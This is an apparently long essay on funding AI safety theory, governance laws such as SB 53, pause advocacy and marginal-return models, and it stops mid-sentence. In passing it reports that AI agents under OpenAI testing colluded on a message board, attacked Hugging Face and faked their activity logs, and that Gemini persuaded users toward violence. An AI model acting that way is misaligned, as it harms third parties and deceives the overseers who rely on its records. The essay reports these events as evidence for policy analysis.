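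Even if Dai is right, his argument only partly supports agent foundations. His own examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* include the concentration of power after advanced AI arrives and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Work on these problems needs philosophers, economists and clear writers at least as much as mathematicians. A theorem about self-trust may make a problem precise for 35 specialists without making it any clearer to a minister. Theorists who want to use Dai's argument would need to budget for explaining their results.

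### The danger of drift

Many empirical researchers think theory without experiments will become less relevant to the systems it is supposed to help with. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts that progress in alignment will come the same way. The essay criticises ARC's mathematical work, which at least concerns neural networks. The objection is stronger against agent foundations, which mostly concerns idealised agents.

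Theorists do get one kind of feedback, because a proof is either valid or not. Resolution argues that this gives theory more contact with the truth than experiments that simply push up a score. But a valid proof only shows that a theorem follows from its definitions. If a theorist defines "trust" in a way that leaves out what matters in real systems, every theorem that uses the definition can be correct but useless, and checking the proofs won't reveal the problem. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

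Resolution's own plan is to alternate between theory and experiment. Researchers build a theory to explain some experiments, use it to predict the results of new ones, and run them, so a false idea has to survive both theoretical and experimental checks. Resolution adds that even after a formal proof about its simplified models, an experiment could reduce the remaining doubt. This plan answers the worry about drift well, but theorists can adopt it only where current AI models show the thing they study, which by Altair's own account excludes his work.

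### The money that arrived in 2026

Theory now has far more money than it did when MIRI left. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was its largest ever for AI safety. Resolution says $108 million of that is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. A small part of the money is for grants to other researchers. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far.

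Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. Its other founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It wants principled reasons to expect that a model will behave well outside its tests, instead of waiting to see whether it does.

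One kind of reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if training lasts long enough and uses enough data. Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks. For example, a method in which AI systems debate each other might be safe once both sides debate as well as they can, but training may never get them to that point. Game theory and learning theory could show when it does.

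Agent foundations is a small part of this. Resolution lists five areas of interest: supervising AI on work people can't easily check, the theory of learning, mathematical estimates of what networks will do, game theory, and the structure of models' personalities. Agent foundations is one of three topics under game theory. If the five areas received equal shares, and the three topics split game theory's share equally, agent foundations would get a fifteenth of the money, or about $7 million of the firm grant and $11 million of the full $160 million. Counting only that $11 million, instead of all $160 million, would cut the highest estimate of identified money for agent foundations from $235 million to about $86 million.

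The true share could be zero, because Resolution will start with only some of its areas. But a fifteenth of its planned staff would be three to five people, a large addition to such a small field. Some of them may already work in the field, as Resolution admits that it could worsen a shortage of experienced researchers by hiring from the same pool as everyone else.

Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is the other large new project. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. Coefficient Giving approved a first $10 million for it within 12 days of the first conversation. The first full semester begins in January 2027. According to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, the institute was still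 looking for other funders in November.

MAISI is directly linked to agent foundations through its co-founder, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, but its stated aim is closer to interpretability. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman asks how anyone could work out from the "pile of numbers" in a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. The institute will hold seminars and working groups like a university department, and publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long.

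The $10 million is mainly a bet on people. It will test Wentworth's claim that highly skilled outsiders can see ways into problems that others avoid, although one semester is a short time to learn a new subject. Tsimerman had announced in July that he would join OpenAI, so the grant may also have helped create an independent institute when the alternative was one more researcher at a company.

Other theoretical projects also fall mostly outside agent foundations. ARC is working on what Christiano and Wiblin call a backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* puts ARC's staff at eight and describes their goal as a formula for predicting what an AI system will do. The Alignment Project, the British fund that OpenAI supports, makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million in fields such as complexity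 theory, game theory and cryptography. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of the fund's research agendas, is about how training shapes what a model does in new situations. The growth in funding has therefore mostly gone to the mathematics of training, supervision and neural networks. The $160 million headline gives a donor who thinks the theory of agents is neglected little reason to change that view.

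### What would count as success

Nobody can test a theory of superhuman agents on a real one, so funders need other signs of progress. One is a definition that explains more than it was designed to explain. Philosophers and mathematicians had been proposing requirements for good reasoning about uncertain mathematics since at least 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues collected these requirements and showed that many follow from the one rule about traders. This makes the rule less likely to be arbitrary, though all the requirements came from human intuition and might be the wrong ones for AI.

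Negative results can be successes too. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski showed that no computer could even approximate one earlier proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which gave later researchers a reason not to build on it. Resolution says it will look for evidence that alignment is hard as well as for solutions, and that it is staying outside the AI companies partly so that it is free to publicise such evidence. A clear proof that a popular safety method must fail under realistic conditions could change what a developer or a government does, even if nobody had a better method.

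Citations are weaker evidence, because a small group of theorists can keep citing each other. Interest from outside the group is stronger evidence, especially when it comes from people who build or test models. Resolution expects that some ideas from agent foundations could improve methods for existing language models. One documented case of this would be more useful to a funder than ten more theorems.

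A funder can also track whether a theory's assumptions are becoming more realistic. Demski's second paper on trust made its agents slightly more realistic than those in the first, and a series of such steps could eventually reach assumptions that some trained system roughly meets. Before making a grant, the funder could ask the theorist to name the least realistic assumption in the current work and explain how they would remove it. If the work still relies on that assumption three years later, and no theorem shows why it must, the funder has a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

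## What money spent on governance, pause and coordination has bought

Philanthropic money has helped pass three American state laws on frontier AI and has moved more than 150 people into technology policy jobs. It has not yet produced an agreement that limits how fast companies develop AI. The oldest of the three laws, California's SB 53, fell short in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face and the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

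Returns differ between researching policy, providing governments with staff and skills, campaigning for particular laws, and working for a pause or treaty. In each case it is hard to tell what a grant changed, because several groups usually push for the same result and each can truthfully say it helped.

### Policy research

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in London, is one of the field's largest research groups. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists spending of $11.9 million for the year, almost double the 2024 figure, and 40 full-time staff. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

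Some of GovAI's research gives officials numbers they would otherwise lack. Luca Righetti, for example, estimated how much AI could raise the risk of bioterrorism. He considered a case in which AI helps science graduates plan attacks and raises by 10 percentage points the share who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator could use this estimate to decide which test results should trigger safeguards, although the experts and forecasters who reviewed it were very uncertain.

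GovAI also reports more direct influence. Its researchers gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, and one researcher, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the European Union's Code of Practice as a vice-chair. The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The role gave Anderljung access, but the European Commission would have found another vice-chair if he had declined, so his influence is the difference between the code he helped write and the one his replacement would have helped write. A funder could estimate that difference by comparing drafts from before and after his comments and asking officials which changes they were already planning.

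Other claims are easier to check. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation, and Gemini's compliance rate on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points. The order of events and the measured change make it plausible that FAR.AI contributed, but Founders Pledge is not neutral, since it gave FAR.AI $500,000.

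### Staff and skills inside governments

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them in the US government and in think tanks. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* presents this as a way to connect technical experts with government. A fellowship notice from Rutgers University lists placements at the White House, the Department of Commerce and Senate committees, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

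Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records a gift of $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It lists Horizon's highest annual expenses as $5.2 million. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) quotes Horizon's claim that it enabled more than 150 people to move into technology policy over three years. At 50 people a year, $5.2 million comes to about $105,000 per person. This is a rough estimate because Horizon also runs workshops and a careers website.

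The cost per person is a poor measure of impact, because some of the 150 would have entered government anyway. The impact of GovAI's fellowships is hard to judge for the same reason. About 60 percent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, but GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 places, so it could choose people who were already likely to succeed. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 45 percent of those applicants also had such jobs a year later, the fellowship would have changed the careers of about 15 in every 100 fellows.

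Even a fellow who would not otherwise have entered government may have little effect there. A funder could ask the fellow's manager to name one decision that the fellow changed. Managers might be too polite to answer frankly, but a programme that has placed 150 people should have several good examples.

Governments also pay for outside expertise. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for frontier models. Founders Pledge gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month project to help the office test models for manipulation before that date, and FAR.AI's grant was partly for the same purpose. A funder can check whether the tests arrived on time and whether the office used them.

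Placing staff in government carries a political risk, because officials may become suspicious of later fellows even if earlier ones gave excellent advice. The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, called Horizon's fellows "a small army" in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and pointed out that some had worked on policies that matter to the effective altruism movement.

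### How California's SB 53 became law

Encode, an American advocacy group, says it helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and helped defeat a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. Fortune (2025) described Encode as a three-person organisation shortly after SB 53 passed. Encode's website now lists ten staff. The group names its funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, without giving amounts, and says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies.

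SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024 and that Encode also co-sponsored. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting down a dangerous model, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three academic and policy leaders to head a working group on the subject. The group published its recommendations in June 2025.

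Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a small bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. It had already passed another committee 13 to 0 when the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded no timely opposition to it. Wiener then added duties based on the working group's report. Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means that they promoted it and worked with its author. Unions, Anthropic and many safety organisations supported it.

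Lawmakers narrowed the bill in early September 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says they did this to address opponents' concerns and lists the main changes.

| Provision | Before the cuts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
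| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing serious risks |
| Certain kinds of safety incident | Reportable without harm | Reportable only if they cause harm |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

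The final law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each company writes its own framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

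The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53, arguing that a $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error and that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models. Newsom's working group shared the concern about the threshold. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI later denied opposing the bill. It said it had only sent comments on harmonising the bill with other standards, according to The Decoder.

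People outside the negotiations cannot tell who asked for each cut. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). The San Francisco Public Press asked for Wiener's correspondence with industry, but he did not respond and legislative officials declined to release it. The Public Press also found that Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, which it ended up supporting. A grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported the Public Press's reporting.

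The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to 0, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

### What SB 53 added

Some of SB 53 would probably have passed without a large campaign. The early version, which included whistleblower protections and a computing plan, passed its first committees easily, although business groups later objected to the whistleblower rules. Newsom also had a reason to sign a bill based on a report he had commissioned. Most of the companies SB 53 covers were already publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, made a similar concession in an interview with Qureshi.

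Anthropic's letter also explains why a law might still be worth having. Companies can drop a voluntary practice when competition gets harder, and SB 53 makes that more difficult. The value of a campaign is therefore

gain = (chance of passing with the campaign − chance without it) × value beyond existing practice.

Early in September 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 that month at roughly 75 percent. Suppose the chance would have been 60 percent without a campaign, and that the law's requirements are worth 10 units of safety, 6 of which companies were already providing voluntarily. The law then adds 4 units, and the campaign's expected gain is 15 percent of 4, or 0.6. The 60 percent and the units are invented, but the calculation shows how a successful campaign can have a modest return.

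The sponsors also have to share credit for that gain. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three sponsors. A funder who credited each sponsor with all 0.6 units would count the same gain three times. An equal split can also be wrong, because if any two sponsors could have gotten the bill passed, removing one would have changed nothing.

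It is not yet clear whether the law changes what companies do. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. California's Attorney General said only that the office was committed to enforcing state law. The accusation at least shows that outsiders can now accuse a company of breaking the law, which they could not do if the company had made only a voluntary promise.

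The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the law. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and none were reported. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The research non-profit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so an official could perhaps have argued that the attack qualified. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake.

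Revanur defends SB 53 on the grounds that it builds regulatory capacity in a state that could act quickly if Washington does not, and that each law makes the next one easier. Illinois's SB 315 supports her case, since it requires the third-party audits that California dropped.

New York is evidence against the view that a weak law is a first step toward stronger ones. The original RAISE Act was stronger than California's SB 53, but City & State New York (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing a near copy of the California law. The final deal kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. Hochul's version cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a ban on releasing unsafe models. It also replaced a threshold based on training cost with California's threshold of $500 million in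 revenue, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. California's compromise had given Hochul a respectable reason to weaken the bill. Advocates who accept a weak law as a first step should expect opponents elsewhere to argue that other laws should go no further.

The value of all three laws now depends on how states carry them out and whether the federal government overrides them. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that discourages state regulation of AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), co-written by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. A funder could reasonably spend less on passing a fourth similar law and more on helping states enforce these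 three.

### When opponents spend too

The opponents of AI regulation have far more money than Encode. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, has raised about $125 million. Meta put $65 million into two funds of its own. In New York, a smaller group that Andreessen Horowitz supports spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in 2025, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes how Leading the Future also ran advertisements against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, while he was running for Congress and Governor Hochul was deciding what to do about the bill.

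Economists sometimes model a political contest as a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. If advocates spend a and opponents spend b, then

chance that advocates win = a ÷ (a + b).

Suppose advocates spend $10 million and are considering another $1 million.

| Opponents spend | Advocates' chance now | Gain from another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% | 0.8 points |
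| $10 million | 50% | 2.4 points |
| $100 million | 9% | 0.8 points |

In this model, moderate opposition makes an additional donation more valuable because the outcome is in doubt, but overwhelming opposition makes it less valuable. The return falls further if opponents react. At $100 million, they could cancel the additional $1 million by adding $10 million.

Real politics differs from the model in ways that could favour either side. Revanur argues that money has the most effect on issues few voters care about. Fairshake, a pro-cryptocurrency fund, succeeded with about 90 percent of its candidates in 2024, and people connected with it now help run Leading the Future. She thinks they are repeating the plan on AI, where the public already wants more regulation. The defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws is some evidence for her view.

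New York suggests a limit to her argument. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act in polls, and that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators backed it. The bill became law, but lobbyists and the governor got most of the text they wanted. A 12-line change restricted incident reports to cases of actual harm. Voters who care about AI safety may never hear about a change to a definition, so advocates may get more from a good lawyer in the last month of negotiations than from another round of advertising.

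Nobody appears to have measured how much opposition spending reduced the return on these campaigns. The $125 million covers elections across the country, so comparing it with the budget of a single state campaign exaggerates the imbalance.

### What the pause groups want

Advocates of a pause want much more than SB 53 requires. MIRI, with a budget of about $7.5 million a year, has the most detailed plan. In November 2025 its governance researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI applications. The halt would last until development could resume without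 the risk of catastrophe. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for this did not yet exist.

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, asks countries first to set up domestic laws and institutions that would stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and then to build an international system to keep the arrangement stable. ControlAI works mainly by briefing legislators. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that organises protests, wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control.

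These groups mostly claim to have won political support, not changes in the law. By late 2025 ControlAI said that more than 100 British parliamentarians backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Politicians risk little by signing a statement, so a funder could ask how many of the signatories later proposed an amendment, voted against their party or raised the subject with a minister. Founders Pledge judged in 2026 that political support for Britain's AI Security Institute had weakened under the current government, so the signatures had not secured even Britain's existing institutions. Founders Pledge gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, $100,000 for polling and communications to defend those institutions.

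### The events of 2026

Several events in 2026 moved the idea of slowing AI development into ordinary politics. In June, Trump ordered the government to test frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Six months earlier, he had signed the order against state regulation. Founders Pledge connects the change to models such as Claude Mythos, which can break into computer networks on its own, and concludes that once models are capable enough, governments have to respond, whatever their politics.

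The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Engadget and Fortune (2026) both report that it also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

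Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Neither company promised to slow down by a particular amount.

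Governments went less far. Axios reported on 25 September that, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. He had already said the United States would not put on the brakes.

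MIRI's treaty needs the United States, so it is very unlikely while Trump holds his current position. His change of course on testing shows that a president can move quickly after a frightening demonstration, but testing a model before release is much cheaper for the industry than a halt. The channel with China is useful to pause advocates mainly as a start, because two governments that exchange information about accidents may find it easier to discuss inspections later, though the announcement doesn't commit them to that.

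### How much did grantees cause?

The timing suggests that incidents mattered more than advocacy. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 about a month after it disclosed the attack, and more than two years after advocates began campaigning for tougher rules in California. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, so no state office or law helped stop it.

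Advocates still affected what happened next. Because SB 53 existed, an official had to explain publicly why it did not apply, and OpenAI could propose changes to it. METR's independent investigation established that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Without that investigation, the public would have relied much more on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

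Outside audits may be a case of longer-term influence. Wiener's 2024 bill required them, but the 2025 law dropped them. GovAI published research that year on how third parties could check companies' safety frameworks. Illinois then adopted audits, and the White House accord includes them. Advocates seem to have kept the idea alive until politicians needed it, but officials could easily have borrowed it from finance, where outside audits are routine.

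There is less evidence on China. In 2025 Longview's public fund supported discussions on AI and arms control between the United States and China, and the Packard Foundation paid for scientists from different countries to meet. No public account connects these talks to the governments' announcement. A funder could ask participants whether officials requested their papers, or whether any wording from the unofficial talks appeared in the official ones.

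If governments act mainly in response to incidents, the best time to fund governance work is before the next one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a serious incident in the next two years, and a 10 percent chance that legislators then use a particular group's draft law. A grant for that draft would have a 5 percent chance of influencing legislation. Coordination between groups could raise the 10 percent figure. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of organisations prepared responses separately and sometimes contradicted one another. Founders Pledge has since given $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that coordinates about 130 organisations.

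### Objections to a pause

Many funders reject pause work because they think it has almost no chance of success. Its supporters reply that even a tiny chance can justify the spending. Suppose a $10 million campaign raises the chance of an effective treaty from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, and the treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The campaign then reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, which would be a large benefit for $10 million if the catastrophe could kill everyone. But no poll or experiment can distinguish the 0.1 point increase in the treaty's chances from zero. Funders who distrust such estimates can still pay for work that is useful without a treaty, such as methods for tracking chips or a reliable channel for reporting incidents.

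Others worry that demands for a halt will provoke a backlash against milder proposals. Encode, which does not campaign for a halt, has already faced something like this. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home during dinner. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Encode was working with Elon Musk, who was suing the company. But the story spread widely and brought Encode more attention than it had ever had, so pressure from an opponent can also help a campaign.

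Partisanship is a related danger, especially now that a Republican president has promised not to slow down. So far, the divisions do not closely follow party lines. Democratic governors weakened the laws in California and New York, while Encode's coalition against the federal ban included conservative family groups, bereaved mothers and Hollywood actors. Many of these allies care more about children or jobs than about losing control of AI. They may support a law on chatbots but have no interest in a treaty on training, so funders can infer little about support for a pause from the breadth of the coalition.

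If only Anthropic and OpenAI paused, the lead would pass to companies or countries that worry less about safety. This is a strong argument against a careful company pausing alone, but a weaker one against MIRI's proposal, which would bind the United States and China and verify compliance by tracking chips. Verification would have to be very good, however, because a secret project would gain more if everyone else had stopped. Anyone who doubts that inspectors could find such a project should prefer research on verification to campaigns for an early treaty.

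Progress might come in a burst when a pause ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, and a two-year pause stops training but not chip production. The first developer to resume could use nine times as much computing power as before without building any of the models in between, so researchers would lose the chance to learn from those models' failures. If developers made up 18 months of lost progress almost at once, the pause would have delayed dangerous systems by only six months and made their arrival more abrupt.

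To reduce the danger of a burst of progress after a pause, a treaty could limit chips and research as well as training, as MIRI proposes, and raise the permitted size of models in steps. Both measures would make the agreement harder to negotiate. A short pause on training alone is the easiest version to explain to voters, but also the most likely to be followed by such a burst.

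## Comparing expected returns at the margin

Past results mostly show average returns. To decide where new money should go, a funder needs to compare marginal returns. The usual rule in economics is to move money until the last dollar does the same amount of good in every line of work that receives funding.

Suppose the last dollar does 3 units of good in governance and 2 in interpretability. Moving one dollar from interpretability to governance then gains about 1 unit. As more money moves, diminishing returns lower the figure for governance and raise the one for interpretability, until the two are equal and moving more no longer helps. A funder should give nothing to an area if the first dollar there would do less good than the last dollar elsewhere.

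### Logarithmic returns

To turn the rule into amounts, a funder has to assume how quickly returns diminish. One common assumption is that the total good is

U = Σ aᵢ ln(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is what all funders together spend on line i, aᵢ is a weight for how much good that line can do, and ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises by the same amount every time xᵢ doubles, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million.

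The marginal return on line i is the slope of its curve, aᵢ/xᵢ. Moving a small sum ε from line j to line i changes the total good by

ε × (aᵢ/xᵢ − aⱼ/xⱼ).

Once aᵢ/xᵢ is the same in every line the funder supports, moving money between those lines no longer helps. Total spending on each should therefore be proportional to its weight, so a line with four times the weight of another should have four times the total spending.

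The essay *Where I Am Donating in 2025* applies the same logic to work on how AI will affect animals. It assumes an 80 percent chance that an AI aligned with human aims would be good for animals, which leaves a 20 percent chance of a bad outcome. Work on this problem received much less than 20 percent of the money that AI safety did. If returns fall in proportion to spending, the next dollar would do more good on this work than on AI safety.

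In *Part 4* of a series on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues for a "law of logarithmic returns" in fields that contain many separate problems. He expects it to apply to lobbying for a range of policy changes as well as to research. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $100,000 each, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, and solving any of them does the same good. If people start with the cheapest, the first $1 million solves ten problems, the next $10 million solves ten more, and the next $100 million solves the last ten. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending therefore brings the same additional benefit.

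Some evidence fits this pattern. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that other causes may also have slowed approvals. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a similar law in 1978, after comparing the number of first-rate scientific discoveries with the resources that went into science.

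The law also suggests a way to measure a weight. Cotton-Barratt supposes that spending on medical research grows 3 percent a year and adds about six months of healthy life expectancy every decade. On these assumptions, each 3 percent increase in spending adds about 0.6 months, and each doubling adds about 14 months. AI safety has rough figures for growth in spending and staff, but no measure of progress comparable to life expectancy, so funders have to set the weights for AI safety by judgement.

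### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that other funders spend $200 million on interpretability, $10 million on agent foundations and $190 million on governance. The weights are 5, 2 and 8 respectively, and a new funder has $50 million to add.

| Line of work | Others spend | Weight | Return on the first dollar | Best grant | Return on the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 200 | 5 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 (no grant) |
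| Agent foundations | 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 40 | 0.040 |
| Governance | 190 | 8 | 0.042 | 10 | 0.040 |

Agent foundations starts with by far the highest marginal return, so the first 37.5 goes there. That brings its total to 47.5 and lowers its return to 0.042, the same as governance. The funder then gives 2.5 of the remaining 12.5 to agent foundations and 10 to governance, which keeps their returns equal as both fall to 0.04. Interpretability gets nothing because even its first dollar would return only 0.025.

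The new funder gives the most money to agent foundations, even though it has the lowest weight, because others spend so little on it. A funder who controlled all 450 would spend 150 on interpretability, 60 on agent foundations and 240 on governance, which would make the marginal return 0.033 in all three. Others already spend 50 more than that on interpretability, and the new funder can't move this money, so returns stay unequal.

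The best division adds 3.63 to U. Giving all 50 to agent foundations adds 3.58, while giving all 50 to interpretability adds only 1.12. In this example, the funder gains much more by choosing the right line of work than by working out the exact split.

Changing one weight at a time gives very different grants:

| Change in weight | Interpretability | Agent foundations | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
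| None | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Agent foundations from 2 to 1 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Agent foundations from 2 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Governance from 8 to 6 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Interpretability from 5 to 10 | 17 | 33 | 0 |

Lowering governance's weight by a quarter removes its grant. Interpretability receives money only if its weight is above 8. Two people could therefore recommend opposite grants even if they agree that governance matters more than interpretability, and interpretability more than agent foundations.

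The spending figures matter as much as the weights. Publicly identified money for agent foundations was between $0.2 million and $235 million, depending on how people classify grants. With a fixed weight, the marginal returns at those two figures differ more than a thousandfold. Headcounts are a steadier basis, and McAleese lists 122 FTEs in interpretability, 8 in agent foundations and 489 in non-technical work. Using those numbers as xᵢ, with the same invented weights, gives marginal returns of 0.041, 0.25 and 0.016. Agent foundations still comes first, but governance drops from second place to last.

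### When the logarithm fails

The law depends on assumptions about a field's problems. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the resources needed to solve these problems vary widely, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. Interpretability fits these assumptions fairly well because it has many separate problems. Agent foundations may not, since most of its value could come from one successful theory of agents. Pause work may not either, if an effective treaty would be worth far more than every smaller agreement. In such cases a funder should estimate how much a grant raises the chance of the one large success.

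The formula is also unreliable for very small fields. As xᵢ approaches zero, aᵢ/xᵢ becomes infinite, so the formula allocates some money to every empty field with a positive weight. Cotton-Barratt thinks returns may be higher than logarithmic when a field is new and lower when it is nearly finished. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of leading contributors, which found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. If agent foundations had square-root returns and the same starting marginal return of 0.2, its marginal return after a grant of 50 would still be 0.082. This is almost twice the figure for governance, so the whole 50 would go to agent foundations.

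Comparing small changes in funding can mislead when a project has fixed costs. If a new theory institute needs $30 million before it can do any useful work, the first million has no effect by itself, so a funder who compares only small changes would never fund it. The funder has to compare whole plans, such as $40 million for an institute against $40 million for existing groups. A funder with only $20 million should give it elsewhere unless others will pay the rest. Political campaigns can also have thresholds, because a bill that falls one vote short may change nothing.

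### How the lines affect each other's value

The formula for U adds up separate benefits, as if the value of governance had nothing to do with progress in research. But a pause is worth more if researchers can use the additional time, and slow research is worth more if a pause is likely. A simple model can include both effects. Let

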